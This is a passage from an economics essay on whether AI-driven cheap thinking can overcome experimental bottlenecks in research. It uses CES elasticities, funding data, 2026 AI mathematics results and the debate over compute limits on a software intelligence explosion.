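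This is a good reason to expect ε to be higher over decades than over a few years, but a weaker reason to expect ε to stay above 1 for very large differences in progress, because people probably take the best opportunities for substitution first. For example, recordings replaced many concerts, but the people who still go to concerts are presumably those who wanted a live performance.

New methods can also remove a bottleneck without making two fields better substitutes. Jones and Tonetti describe how farmers first tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In their model, the task is always tilling, and each invention makes it cheaper. A simulation that replaced a toxicity test would be similar. Toxicologists would still need to know whether a compound is poisonous, but they would no longer need an experiment to find out. Someone who saw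 only that work had shifted from laboratories to computers could easily mistake this for a high ε.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, more optimistically, that overall progress depends on the average rate across areas of technology, not on the slowest area. On this view, a century's worth of progress could happen in a decade even if medicine and particle physics stood still, as long as mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology advanced enough.

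This is right at any given moment, if the average weights each area by its share of spending. Over longer periods, the weights change. Averaging the growth of the two fields in Jones's model with constant weights gives a combined speed-up of 30 times, which is the result for ε = 1. If ε is 0.5, the fast field's weight shrinks as it advances, and the combined speed-up is 12 times even if money can move freely. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that a sector can shrink as it becomes more productive if demand for its products doesn't respond much to price. Their argument therefore works well for the early part of an acceleration, but needs an ε of about 1 or more for the rest.

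### Longevity, productivity and AI capability

The elasticity also depends on what counts as progress. For longevity, it's possible to derive a value between diseases from how death rates add up. If each disease kills people independently of the others, the overall death rate is the sum of the rates from each cause. Let progress against a disease be the factor by which its death rate falls. Overall progress is then

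1/(w₁/Z₁ + w₂/Z₂ + …),

where w is a disease's share of today's deaths and Z is progress against it. This is the CES formula with an elasticity of exactly 0.5. Suppose diseases that cause half of all deaths become 225 times less deadly and the others 4 times less deadly. The death rate falls by a factor of about 8, as in the table above for ε = 0.5 with fixed budgets. The gain in years lived would be much smaller than eightfold, because the risk of dying rises steeply with age.

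This is a precise version of Jones's point about organs, but it gives the elasticity between advances against different diseases. The direct elasticity between clinical research and mathematics or software is probably even lower, because mathematics and software prevent few deaths until somebody uses them in medicine, transport or public health. The main exception would be a treatment that slows ageing itself, which could act on many diseases at once but would still need clinical trials.

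Productivity offers more room for substitution, because people can change what they buy. The evidence suggests an ε between 0.5 and 1 across broad sectors, and perhaps a little higher over long periods as new products appear. Theory and software would then speed up measured growth, but not in proportion to their own progress. Even a modest acceleration adds up. Jones calculates that growth of 2.6% a year would multiply living standards by about 50 over 150 years. At the historical rate of 1.8%, they would rise about 15-fold.

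AI capability is the measure most favourable to software. AI researchers often combine the physical computing used to train a model with the efficiency of the training algorithms into "effective compute". MacAskill and Moorhouse put growth in training compute at about 4.5 times a year and algorithmic progress at about 3 times a year, and multiply the two. By this measure, halving the computing an algorithm needs is equivalent to doubling the number of chips. The elasticity between them is therefore 1 by construction, so the measure can't be used to tell whether better algorithms would keep improving AI if the supply of chips stopped growing. Developing those algorithms also takes computing runs.

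A simple count of published discoveries gives a theorem and a drug equal weight, which makes them perfect substitutes. In the two-field example, the count would rise about 115-fold if budgets stayed fixed, and 225-fold if all the money moved to the fast field.

### Reducing the experiments that other fields need

Mathematics, software and theory can also help by making experiments in other fields more productive, even if a theorem is a poor substitute for a treatment. For example, if a statistician finds a way to run trials with half as many patients, the same number of patients can support twice as many trials.

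In the formula for a single field, the ceiling rises in proportion to the number of experiments, and making each experiment twice as informative has the same effect as running twice as many. Suppose a theoretical field advances by a factor T and makes each experiment in another field T^k times as informative. If T is 1,000, a k of 0.1 doubles the other field's ceiling and a k of 0.3 raises it eightfold. If k stayed positive forever, the other field would have no ceiling, whatever the value of ε.

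Such spillovers may matter more than moving money. In the earlier two-field example from Jones's model, with ε = 0.5 and fixed budgets, if the fast field's progress makes all the remaining work in the slow field more productive with k = 0.1, the slow field speeds up by 6.9 times instead of 4, and overall progress rises from 8 times to 13. Letting funders move money freely, without any spillover, raised overall progress to 12 times. The value of k is invented, but the example shows how much a fairly weak link between fields can do.

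MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways mathematics, software and theory could stand in for experimental discoveries. AI systems could reanalyse old data and make theoretical progress without collecting more. Simulations could replace some physical experiments in biochemistry, materials science, robotics and pharmacokinetics, the study of how the body absorbs and clears drugs. If experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the most useful ones and analysing the results.

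They don't estimate how many experiments this would save. To calculate how much physical work would slow progress, they combine it with cognition using an elasticity of 1. In that calculation, reaching ten times today's rate of progress takes only about 3.7 times as much cognition as it would if physical work were no constraint. An elasticity of 1 rules out a ceiling on how much cognition alone can speed up progress, so this is an optimistic estimate of how much slow experiments would hold back progress.

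A simple search problem shows both the power and the limit of better experimental design. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds has a desired effect. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. If researchers can test mixtures, they can combine half of the compounds, test the mixture, and keep halving the group that contains the right one. This takes about 10 tests, so a little mathematics cuts the number of experiments by a factor of 50.

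Further improvements to the design can't reduce the number of tests much below 10, because a yes-or-no test can at best halve the number of equally likely candidates. Going lower requires knowledge about the compounds themselves. A theory that narrowed the list to eight would reduce the number of tests to three, and one that identified the right compound with certainty would eliminate them. So design tends to give one large gain, while theory can keep reducing the need for experiments as long as it becomes more accurate, though researchers usually need experiments to check whether it has.

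New tools can also create new work. Benjamin Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's observation that computers radically improved important tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the research. Faster analysis makes it worthwhile to pursue questions that used to be impractical, and some of those questions need new measurements. Total spending on experiments can therefore rise even as each result requires fewer experiments.

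Patents can help trace how ideas move between fields, but they track mathematics poorly. Acemoglu and colleagues mapped citations among 633 classes of patents to see which technologies build on which. The map includes only citations from one patent to another, so it misses a theorem that an engineer learned from a textbook. They also found only a modest link between patents and productivity in their data. Mathematics does reach technology, through cryptography and the optimisation methods that airlines use to schedule flights, for example, but these examples don't provide a value for k.

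### AlphaFold as a test

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is probably the best-known case of computation replacing an experiment. Biologists used to determine these shapes in the laboratory. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that determining that many in the laboratory would have taken about 300 billion hours of research, which is roughly 1,500 hours per structure.

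AlphaFold can clearly substitute for experiments to a large extent when the only question is what shape a protein has. But the number of hours saved overstates the benefit, because biologists would never have spent 1,500 hours on most of these proteins. A prediction also provides less information than a measurement. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that AlphaFold doesn't explain why a protein folds as it does, and that experiments can reveal details important for drugs, such as how other molecules attach to the protein. They expect AlphaFold's biggest contributions to come later, as researchers learn to use it.

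The effect on drug development has been much smaller. In Jones's description of cancer research, scientists first identify a harmful mutation and work out the structure and function of the protein involved. They then study how chemical changes inside the cell alter the protein's activity, find a compound that blocks it without serious side effects, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold helps mainly with one early step, finding the protein's structure. If that step accounted for 5% of the cost of a new drug, making that step free would speed up progress by only about 11% in Jones's model, even after developers spent the savings on the other steps.

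Other fields may not have a dataset comparable to the laboratory-determined protein structures used to train AlphaFold. Building one for the effects of drugs on whole organisms, for example, would require a very large number of experiments before a program could start to replace further ones.

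## Would AI move research effort toward these fields, and has it begun to?

When AI makes thinking less expensive, money, people and AI effort can move in different directions. Mathematics could produce many more theorems with AI, for example, without gaining any money or people. Whether research effort is moving toward mathematics, software and theory is therefore a separate question from whether those fields are speeding up.

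Thought-intensive fields gain a larger share of money only if ε exceeds 1. The condition for gaining a larger share of thinking is easier to meet. When cognition gets 1% cheaper, field i's share of all research spending changes by (ε − 1)(α − α_i)%, and the fraction of its budget that goes to cognition falls by α_i(1 − σ)%. Its spending on cognition, as a fraction of all research spending, therefore changes by

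(ε − 1)α − (ε − σ)α_i percent.

The first term is the same for every field, so only the second term can move cognition between fields. Cognition shifts toward thought-intensive fields whenever ε exceeds σ, even if ε is below 1.

The table shows what happens when the price of cognition falls to a tenth of today's. It uses the earlier example, in which thought-intensive fields receive 30% of spending, experiment shares are 0.1 and 0.6, and σ is 0.5.

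| ε | Thought-intensive fields' share of spending | Their share of all cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 30% | 49% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 49% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 59% |
| 1 | 30% | 65% |
| 2 | 60% | 87% |

With ε = 0.8, these fields get a larger share of the world's thinking but a smaller share of its research money. This is possible because thinking takes up a shrinking part of every field's budget, and thought-intensive fields have little else to spend money on.

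If AI systems devote a growing share of their effort to mathematics, that is weak evidence that theorems can replace experiments. It suggests that ε is above roughly 0.5, and only if whoever directs the effort sends it where it is most valuable.

### Who decides what to study

Companies control most research money in the United States. Government agencies there distribute roughly $65 billion a year, largely through peer review of proposals (Bollen, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019, *Rethinking Resource Allocation in Science*). Companies can sell software or patent drugs, but they can't patent theorems, so they may spend too little on theory even if it is a good substitute for experiments. Their budgets also reflect how well advances in different fields substitute for each other as sources of revenue, which may differ from how well they substitute in improving health or productivity.

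Public funders are slow to move money between fields. A review panel usually compares proposals within one field, so it rarely chooses between, say, cancer research and number theory. Applying is also expensive. Bollen and colleagues cite Canadian figures that put the cost of preparing an application at about 40,000 Canadian dollars, more than the 30,000 per person it would take to give every qualified researcher a basic grant. A scientist who wants to change fields faces this cost and has a weaker record than the other applicants.

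The owners of AI systems are new to this list, and they have their own reasons to favour mathematics. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it tests its models on open research problems during development. Mathematics suits this purpose well because a computer can often check the answer. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that companies also see the combination of machine learning and mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence. An AI company could therefore pay for a lot of mathematics even if nobody needed the theorems. Prestige may matter too, since Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google have also announced mathematical results.

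It isn't always clear who picks the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect OpenAI's model generates its own problems. Some of the questions it answered are so specific, or run so counter to what experts believed, that these mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI thought of them. OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked. Smartmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that an independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted has since proposed that AI companies disclose how they select problems.

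Shifting research effort to where results are easiest, instead of most valuable, can reduce overall progress. In Benjamin Jones's model with two equally weighted fields, suppose AI speeds up one field 225 times and the other 4 times. With ε = 0.5 and equal budgets, overall progress is 8 times today's rate. If funders reward the number of results and give the fast field 90% of the money, the count of results rises from about 115 times today's level to about 200 times. But overall progress falls from 8 times to 1.6 times, because the slow field has lost most of its budget. If ε were 2, the same shift would raise overall progress from 72 times to 110 times. A rule that sends money wherever results are cheapest could therefore be nearly right or very wrong, depending on ε, which nobody has measured.

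### The pivot penalty

Even when a move is worthwhile, people may make it slowly. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when scientists and inventors depart from their earlier work. They measured the size of each move by comparing the journals cited in a researcher's new paper with those cited in their earlier papers. A biologist who cites the same biology journals as before has hardly moved, while one who switches to citing only economics journals has moved about as far as possible. They made a similar comparison for inventors using patents.

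The further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact their new work had. This held across fields, career stages, levels of productivity, and types of collaboration and funding. Hill and colleagues conclude that adapting is very difficult and becoming more so.

Researchers may change field because their old work was going badly, in which case moving might not be what lowers their impact. The COVID-19 pandemic helps address this concern because it gave many successful researchers an outside reason to switch, and those who moved further still had lower impact. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier version suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' editorial preferences might explain part of the pattern, and that the benefits of pivoting deserved more attention.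 For example, a newcomer's work might take longer to attract notice without being worse.

A penalty of this kind keeps people from moving in response to small changes in the value of research. Suppose someone who moves is half as productive as a specialist in the new field. Moving is then worthwhile only if an extra specialist in the new field is worth more than twice as much as one in the old field. In the example above, a 10% fall in the price of cognition changes the relative cost of advances in the two groups of fields by only about 5%, so nobody would move, but a tenfold fall could be enough.

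New researchers can shift the balance without anyone changing field. If careers last 35 years, newcomers replace two-sevenths of the workforce in ten years. If all of them chose thought-intensive fields, those fields' share of researchers could rise from 30% to 50% in that decade. That is unrealistically fast, because universities would first have to hire the teachers. But the pivot penalty matters much less over a generation than over a few years.

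### Free movement and no movement

*GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects by the research organization Epoch AI, includes two extreme assumptions about labour. Workers whose tasks AI takes over either move smoothly to the remaining tasks ("perfect reallocation") or leave the labour force for good ("complete displacement"). The model covers the whole economy, but the same contrast applies to research.

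Suppose that, of 100 equally productive researchers, 30 work in mathematics and 70 in laboratories, and AI takes over all of the mathematicians' work. If the mathematicians can move freely, the laboratories gain 30 people, or 43% more labour. If they can't move, the laboratories gain nothing. If they move but are half as productive as the people already there, the gain is 21%.

In this example, people move toward experiments while AI effort goes to mathematics. People may well move in this direction in practice too. That would help with a bottleneck in hands-on work, but not with one caused by waiting for patients or cells.

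*GATE* leaves out partial reallocation because it is hard to model. Workers would have to consider when AI will automate each task as well as how productive they are at it today. Researchers face the same problem, since a mathematician who spends three years retraining in computational biology may find that AI has already automated the work they trained for.

### Do AI agents escape the penalty?

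An AI system can work on number theory and protein design on the same day, and its work on one doesn't make it worse at the other. Unlike a human researcher who changes fields, it doesn't have to restart a career or rebuild a reputation. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on October 6 cover 372 groups of results, in areas from geometry to mathematical logic and theoretical computer science, and no human mathematician works at the frontier of all these areas.

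But AI systems are much better at some fields than others. Their use in a new field is limited by how well they perform there, whereas for people the difficulty of moving depends on the field they start in. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's *AI in Science* (2026) describes a "jagged frontier", in which the returns to AI tools differ between data-rich biology and parts of physics where informative anomalies are rare. The tools also help more with some stages of research, such as design, than with others, such as coming up with questions.

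The people and equipment that AI works with are harder to move between fields than AI itself. The specialists who check its results are subject to the pivot penalty, and laboratory equipment such as microscopes can't be used to prove theorems. *GATE* includes adjustment costs for computing and other equipment, so even money can take time to become useful in a new field. AI effort is therefore likely to move first, then money, then equipment and people.

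### Mathematics after October 6

AI effort has clearly reached mathematics, but little money is involved. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results on problems that had each been open for at least a decade, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* puts the computing cost at roughly $2,000. Even spending that much on each of the roughly 4,000 problems behind the October release would have cost $8 million, less than 1% of the $1.2 billion that American universities spent on mathematics and statistics in fiscal year 2024.

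Some problems may cost far more. OpenAI said in September that its model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were also working on it, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas and then spent some $15 million on computing. OpenAI has denied their allegations, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Even $15 million would be only a little over 1% of the universities' budget for the field. These figures leave out staff and the cost of training the model. Training would cost much more, but OpenAI would presumably spread that cost over many other uses.

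So the output of mathematics has jumped while spending on it has barely changed. A steep fall in price would produce this pattern whatever the value of ε. The effect of that fall on budgets will depend on whether funders pay for more mathematics or decide they can now get it cheaply.

#### How the results have held up

Later checks have found errors, but not widespread failure. Besides the three manuscripts it withdrew, OpenAI revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI said an internal audit caught the errors, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. A company representative said OpenAI released about half of the results without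 full verification. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Formal checking doesn't ensure that the written proof matches the one the computer checked. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the computer-checked version of the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the result is still valid, but mathematicians can't learn the checked proof by reading the paper.

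Checking has become the scarce input. At one month per manuscript, reviewing all 722 would take an expert 60 years, which would probably cost more than the computing did. Some of the papers are hard even for specialists to read. *Information Age* reports that a senior mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said he would have binned it as a journal editor.

On October 26, OpenAI announced three more results, including a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain problems must take to solve. Two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, are examining the disproof with Ryan Williams of MIT. Williams says they are not being paid. OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof that accompanies another result, about the equations behind particle physics, while five physicists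 decide what to do with it.

This does move people's time from their own questions to ones that an AI company or its model chose. But the shift is almost entirely within mathematics and theoretical physics, and it won't show up in budgets because much of the work is unpaid.

*Quanta Magazine* reports that some mathematicians are also leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and start-ups such as Harmonic and Axiom Math. In official statistics, these moves would count as a loss for university mathematics and a gain for software or AI research, though thought-intensive research as a whole might not have gained anyone.

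### More code, few extra users

Software has the most money of the thought-intensive fields, so it is the best place to look for a change that would matter to research as a whole. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026.

These figures measure output, so they don't show whether software gained money or people. They do suggest a bottleneck between writing code and releasing something useful. If coding activity rises 2.8-fold and everything else that goes into a release stays the same, the CES formula gives a 1.3-fold rise in releases both when σ is 0.5 and coding has a weight of 36%, and when σ is 1 and coding has a weight of 25%. Releases have a ceiling in the first case but not in the second, so the gap between code and releases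 doesn't show whether there is a limit to how far coding alone can raise releases.

The flat downloads are more informative about reallocation. If people don't use the extra software, each additional release adds less to overall progress than earlier ones did, and a funder who cares about use has less reason to move money into software. Downloads are an imperfect measure, because users have limited time and a program that only a few laboratories download could still be valuable to science.

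### AI goes where the data are

Most scientists who use AI seem to use it in their existing field. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to detect AI use from titles and abstracts, and identified about 311,000 papers that used AI, or 0.75% of the total. The share of papers using AI grew fastest in biology, where it rose about 52-fold.

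Scientists who use AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who don't, but their work collectively covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar topics lie close together, then compared equal-sized batches of AI and non-AI papers. The AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely. Follow-on engagement between scientists was also 22% lower.

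The narrowing favored topics with a lot of data. Hao and colleagues tested other explanations, including funders' priorities, and found almost no relation between these and where scientists adopted AI. This is fairly direct evidence that research effort moves toward topics where the work is easier. It also fits the earlier worry about theory that depends on data.

Hao and colleagues left out mathematics and computer science, so their data can't show whether anyone moved into those fields. Most of the papers they studied predate language models. Scientists who adopted AI may also have differed from their colleagues beforehand, although their advantages in output and citations persisted when they were compared with people who had similar early careers.

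Grant data also suggest that AI is entering experimental fields. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, supported 58,746 projects in fiscal year 2025. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026) classifies 15.9% of them as AI projects, with an average award of about $675,000, compared with $595,000 for the rest. Multiplying these figures gives about $6.3 billion for AI projects, more than five times what universities spend on all of mathematics and statistics. A project with an AI component may still spend most of its money on laboratory work, and a single year's figures can't show a trend. But funders have evidently been willing to pay for a lot of AI in biomedicine, so there is less need to move money out of biomedicine to benefit from AI.

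Grant proposals also show how AI changes project budgets. Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, studied funded and unfunded applications to a large international funding agency. Projects that used AI devoted more of their resources to people, had larger teams and took on a wider range of tasks. Their scientific outcomes were only modestly better, and the improvement was mainly among the most successful projects.

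This result doesn't give a value for σ, because spending on people isn't the same as spending on cognition. It appears to conflict with a σ below 1, which implies that cheaper thinking should take up a smaller share of the budget, but there are other possible explanations. The tasks that expanded included experimentation as well as ideation, so some of the extra people may have been running experiments. Teams may also need more specialists while they learn to use AI, and applicants who propose AI projects may have preferred large teams anyway.

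Hao and colleagues found the opposite pattern in team size. AI papers had 19% fewer authors, and the number of junior scientists fell by 31%. Both findings can be right, since a large funded team can publish many papers with a few authors each.

### Will mathematics gain people before it loses them?

In *AI and the Research Team*, Fourie (2026) presents a model in which AI first enlarges research teams and then shrinks them. A team leader supplies judgment, and the other members carry out tasks such as writing code, running experiments and developing proofs. AI makes these tasks cheaper, so the leader takes on more work and needs more people for the parts that AI can't do. Eventually AI does nearly everything, and the leader needs fewer people.

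In Fourie's benchmark, an AI task costs a tenth as much as a human one, and doubling execution raises a team's output by about 52%. If AI can in principle do every task, the number of members besides the leader reaches 2.2 times its original level when AI does half of the work. It peaks at 6.5 times when AI does about 93%, falls to 2.5 times at 99% and then drops to zero. If 90% of the tasks always need a person, as they might in an organic chemistry laboratory, the number of members rises by 14% and never falls.

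To find out which fields are closest to a peak, Fourie scored 3,600 abstracts from 30 fields by how much physical work the research involved. Average scores ranged from 0 in algebra and theoretical computer science to above 0.9 in organic chemistry. Seven fields scored low enough for team size to peak in the benchmark. The model therefore implies that people would first move into mathematics and later out of it.

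The early growth depends on the assumption that a team can produce any number of results without lowering the value of the next one, which here means a very high ε. If the value of theorems falls as their number grows, mathematics would gain fewer people at first and begin to lose them sooner.

So far there is no sign of either phase. Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers through 36,186 preprints and scored how physical each person's earlier work had been. Through December 2025, as AI improved, the trend in authors per paper did not detectably differ between researchers in the same field whose earlier work was more physical and those whose work was less so. The data may end too early to show an effect. In a survey from February and March 2026, 20% of quantitative social scientists regularly used coding agents, and the surge in use began in late December 2025.

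In Fourie's central forecast, team size in algebra and theoretical computer science peaks in 2027 if AI capability alone sets the pace, and in 2028 with a realistic delay. This assumes teams eventually adopt AI for all the tasks it can do. If adoption levels off somewhere between 80% and 100%, team size has only about a 50% chance of peaking at all. Counting authors could also miss the change, because a laboratory can grow by running more projects with the same number of authors on each.

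### Money for laboratories

Some money may be moving toward experiments instead. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that autonomous science moves spending away from salaries and toward computing clusters, specialist data, software and automated laboratories. The argument is based on what such research requires, not on measurements of what funders have bought. It also groups spending on thinking, which is mostly what computing clusters supply, with spending on the trials that automated laboratories run.

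Some researchers want AI developers to give experiments more weight. *The Thrill of Surprise*, the University of Chicago project page for Hao and colleagues' study, links major discoveries to new ways of observing nature and calls for AI that expands "sensory and experimental capacity—not just cognition". It predicts, however, that incentives will keep steering scientists toward refining what they already know.

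Large investments in automated laboratories would not show that ε is below 1. In the example at the start of this section, a tenfold fall in the price of cognition raises experiments' share of all research spending from 45% to 68% if ε is 0.8. If ε is 2, the share still rises to 48%, even as money moves into thought-intensive fields. Investors would have reason to build laboratories in both cases, and only the size of the increase would distinguish the two.

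Automated laboratories also make experiments cheaper, which weakens the pressure to reallocate. If AI cut the price of thinking to a tenth and robots cut the price of experiments by the same factor, the relative price of the two would stay the same, and so would each field's share of spending. But robots can't shorten a five-year trial, so the pressure would remain strongest in fields where experiments take a fixed amount of time.

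AI effort has moved into mathematics and some mathematicians have moved to AI companies, but there is no good evidence so far that research budgets are shifting toward thought-intensive fields. A clear answer would require several years of spending data by field from after AI made research thinking much cheaper. The university spending figures for fiscal year 2024 predate nearly all of the developments described here.

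## Does the same argument apply inside AI research?

Experiments in AI research range from an afternoon's test on one chip to months of training a full-size model. If AI systems supplied far more thinking but no more chips, a laboratory could shift effort toward research that needs little computing, much as funders could shift money from medicine to mathematics.

The table divides an imaginary laboratory's research budget among five such directions. Laboratories don't publish these figures, so the percentages are guesses.

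| Direction | What it needs computing for | Share of budget | Computing's share of its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Checking predictions | 2% | 5% |
| Better use of existing models | Running the models on test tasks | 15% | 40% |
| Data work | Generating data and testing their effect | 20% | 50% |
| Small-scale tests | Training small models | 25% | 60% |
| Full-scale training | Runs close in size to the largest | 38% | 95% |

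Computing then makes up about two-thirds of all research cost, and χ is 0.25, compared with a working value of 0.1 for research as a whole. If σ is 0.5 within every direction, the laboratory's overall elasticity exceeds 1 when ε is above 2.5.

An ε that high is plausible here because all five directions serve one goal, a more capable AI system, though it is hard to believe for oncology and number theory. The gains from these directions also tend to multiply. If better data halves the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, and a better architecture halves it again, the laboratory needs a quarter of the original amount. Two data improvements that each halved the computing needed would have the same effect. As long as gains combine like this, it doesn't matter which direction they come from, and ε is very high.

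Gains don't always combine so neatly. Some advances depend on each other, as when a new training method works only with a new kind of data. And a better way of using an existing model may add nothing once the next model does as well without it.

### Epoch's case for an early bottleneck

Much of the debate about computing concerns a possible software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace without more chips. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that a shortage of computing would probably end such an explosion early. They knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they borrowed the 0.7 elasticity between capital and labour in American manufacturing from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 paper. At that value, they write, the acceleration would stop before software became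 ten times as efficient.

With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.7 caps the rate of progress at about 5 times today's. Ten times as much thinking would raise the rate to about 2.4 times today's, just under half the cap. The acceleration would fade by that point only if new ideas also became harder to find.

The borrowed figure already includes the effect of sales moving between plants and industries. It therefore applies to AI research only if research directions are about as varied, and about as easy to substitute for one another, as American factories are.

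Epoch AI also reports that, among the areas of software it has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental computing and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that computing helps, but computing would also help if σ were 1 or more. Epoch AI adds that programming tools have automated much of researchers' coding without dramatically accelerating science. Erdil and Barnett admit that all this evidence is of low quality.

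### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson of Forethought replied that figures from manufacturing probably exaggerate the bottleneck. Those figures describe what happens when a company has more workers, but AI could also make researchers smarter and faster. He cited a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the company's best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was a factor of six. That would already exceed the ceiling of 5, though eight guesses are weak evidence.

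Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited thinking would speed up AI research by less than 10 times, and he considers even 30 times rather low. Researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every piece of software, whereas a washing-machine factory has few comparable options. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so σ is between 0.83 and 1.

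This range comes from an intuition about the ceiling, and converting a ceiling into an elasticity requires a weight for computing. Davidson uses one half, reasoning that laboratories pay a lot for talent and their researchers still ask for more chips. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) uses about two-thirds, which lowers the ceilings considerably.

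| σ | ρ | Ceiling if computing has a weight of 1/2 | Ceiling if it has a weight of 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.43 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 | 58 |

With the higher weight, a ceiling of 30 requires a ρ of about −0.12. Someone who shares Davidson's intuition about the ceiling but thinks computing matters more than thinking should therefore expect σ to be even closer to 1.

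Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%. He defines it as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

### Is one cheap route enough?

The CES formula describes a "weakest link", because progress stalls if either input does. Davidson thinks AI research may be closer to a "strongest link", since there are several routes to better AI and only one has to work. Each route has its own ρ, and researchers would end up using the most favourable one. He treats this as roughly his most important argument.

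A low need for computing today isn't enough for this. Suppose full-scale training uses 99% of a laboratory's chips and thinking and produces 99% of its progress, while a cheaper route accounts for the other 1%. Advances from the two routes are interchangeable, and computing has a weight of one half in both. Full-scale training has a σ of 0.5, so unlimited thinking can at most double its output. The table shows total progress for two values of σ in the cheaper route.

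| σ in the cheaper route | 1,000× thinking, chips stay put | Ceiling, chips stay put | 1,000× thinking, all chips move | Ceiling, all chips move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 2.3 | none | 32 | none |

Shifting research effort toward less compute-intensive work yields only a small gain unless the laboratory shifts its chips too. The larger gain also requires enough ideas in that work to use a hundred times its present resources. The limit on progress disappears only if the less compute-intensive work has no limit of its own.

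Small-scale tests are the most obvious candidate for easing the bottleneck, but they can mislead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that algorithmic advances from 2012 to 2023 made training 6,930 times as efficient. Changes whose benefit depends on model size account for a factor of 2,700, and changes that help equally at every size account for the remaining factor of 2.6. A laboratory that tested only small models would miss most of the gain unless it could extrapolate from several sizes.

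Extrapolation from small runs to large ones would also have to keep improving. If researchers can always learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size of the largest one, they can run a thousand tests with the compute the largest run uses. But those tests still grow in proportion to the largest run. To escape the bottleneck while the largest models keep growing, researchers would have to learn what they need from runs that are an ever smaller fraction of the largest one's size.

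A reader commenting on Epoch AI's newsletter expects laboratories to have spent tens of billions of dollars on custom training environments by the time AI can automate AI research. If so, the easy gains from data work may already be gone by then. Theory and better use of existing models need no new training runs, but researchers still have to check the results by running models, and longer tasks make those checks more expensive.

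Davidson mentions an extreme case in which AI systems simulate an experiment by working through a neural network's arithmetic in their own reasoning. So thinking could in principle replace experimental computing completely, but the AI systems also run on chips, and simulating the experiment this way would use far more chips than running it.

### When computing grew a hundred-million-fold

The strongest objection from history came from a reader's reply to Forethought's note. According to the reader, the computing available for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold since AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. Human labour in frontier AI research had grown only about 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, one of them should have become nearly useless by itself at some point.

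If ρ = −0.4, the weights are equal today, and labour has grown 3,000-fold, then computing would have been so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only about 1%. That is hard to believe, since a few talented people made a large difference at the time.

The same reader imagined a company whose staff think ten times more slowly than OpenAI's and whose best researcher is as good as OpenAI's median one. If that company would progress ten times more slowly, it would be odd if better thinking stopped helping at exactly the level of today's researchers.

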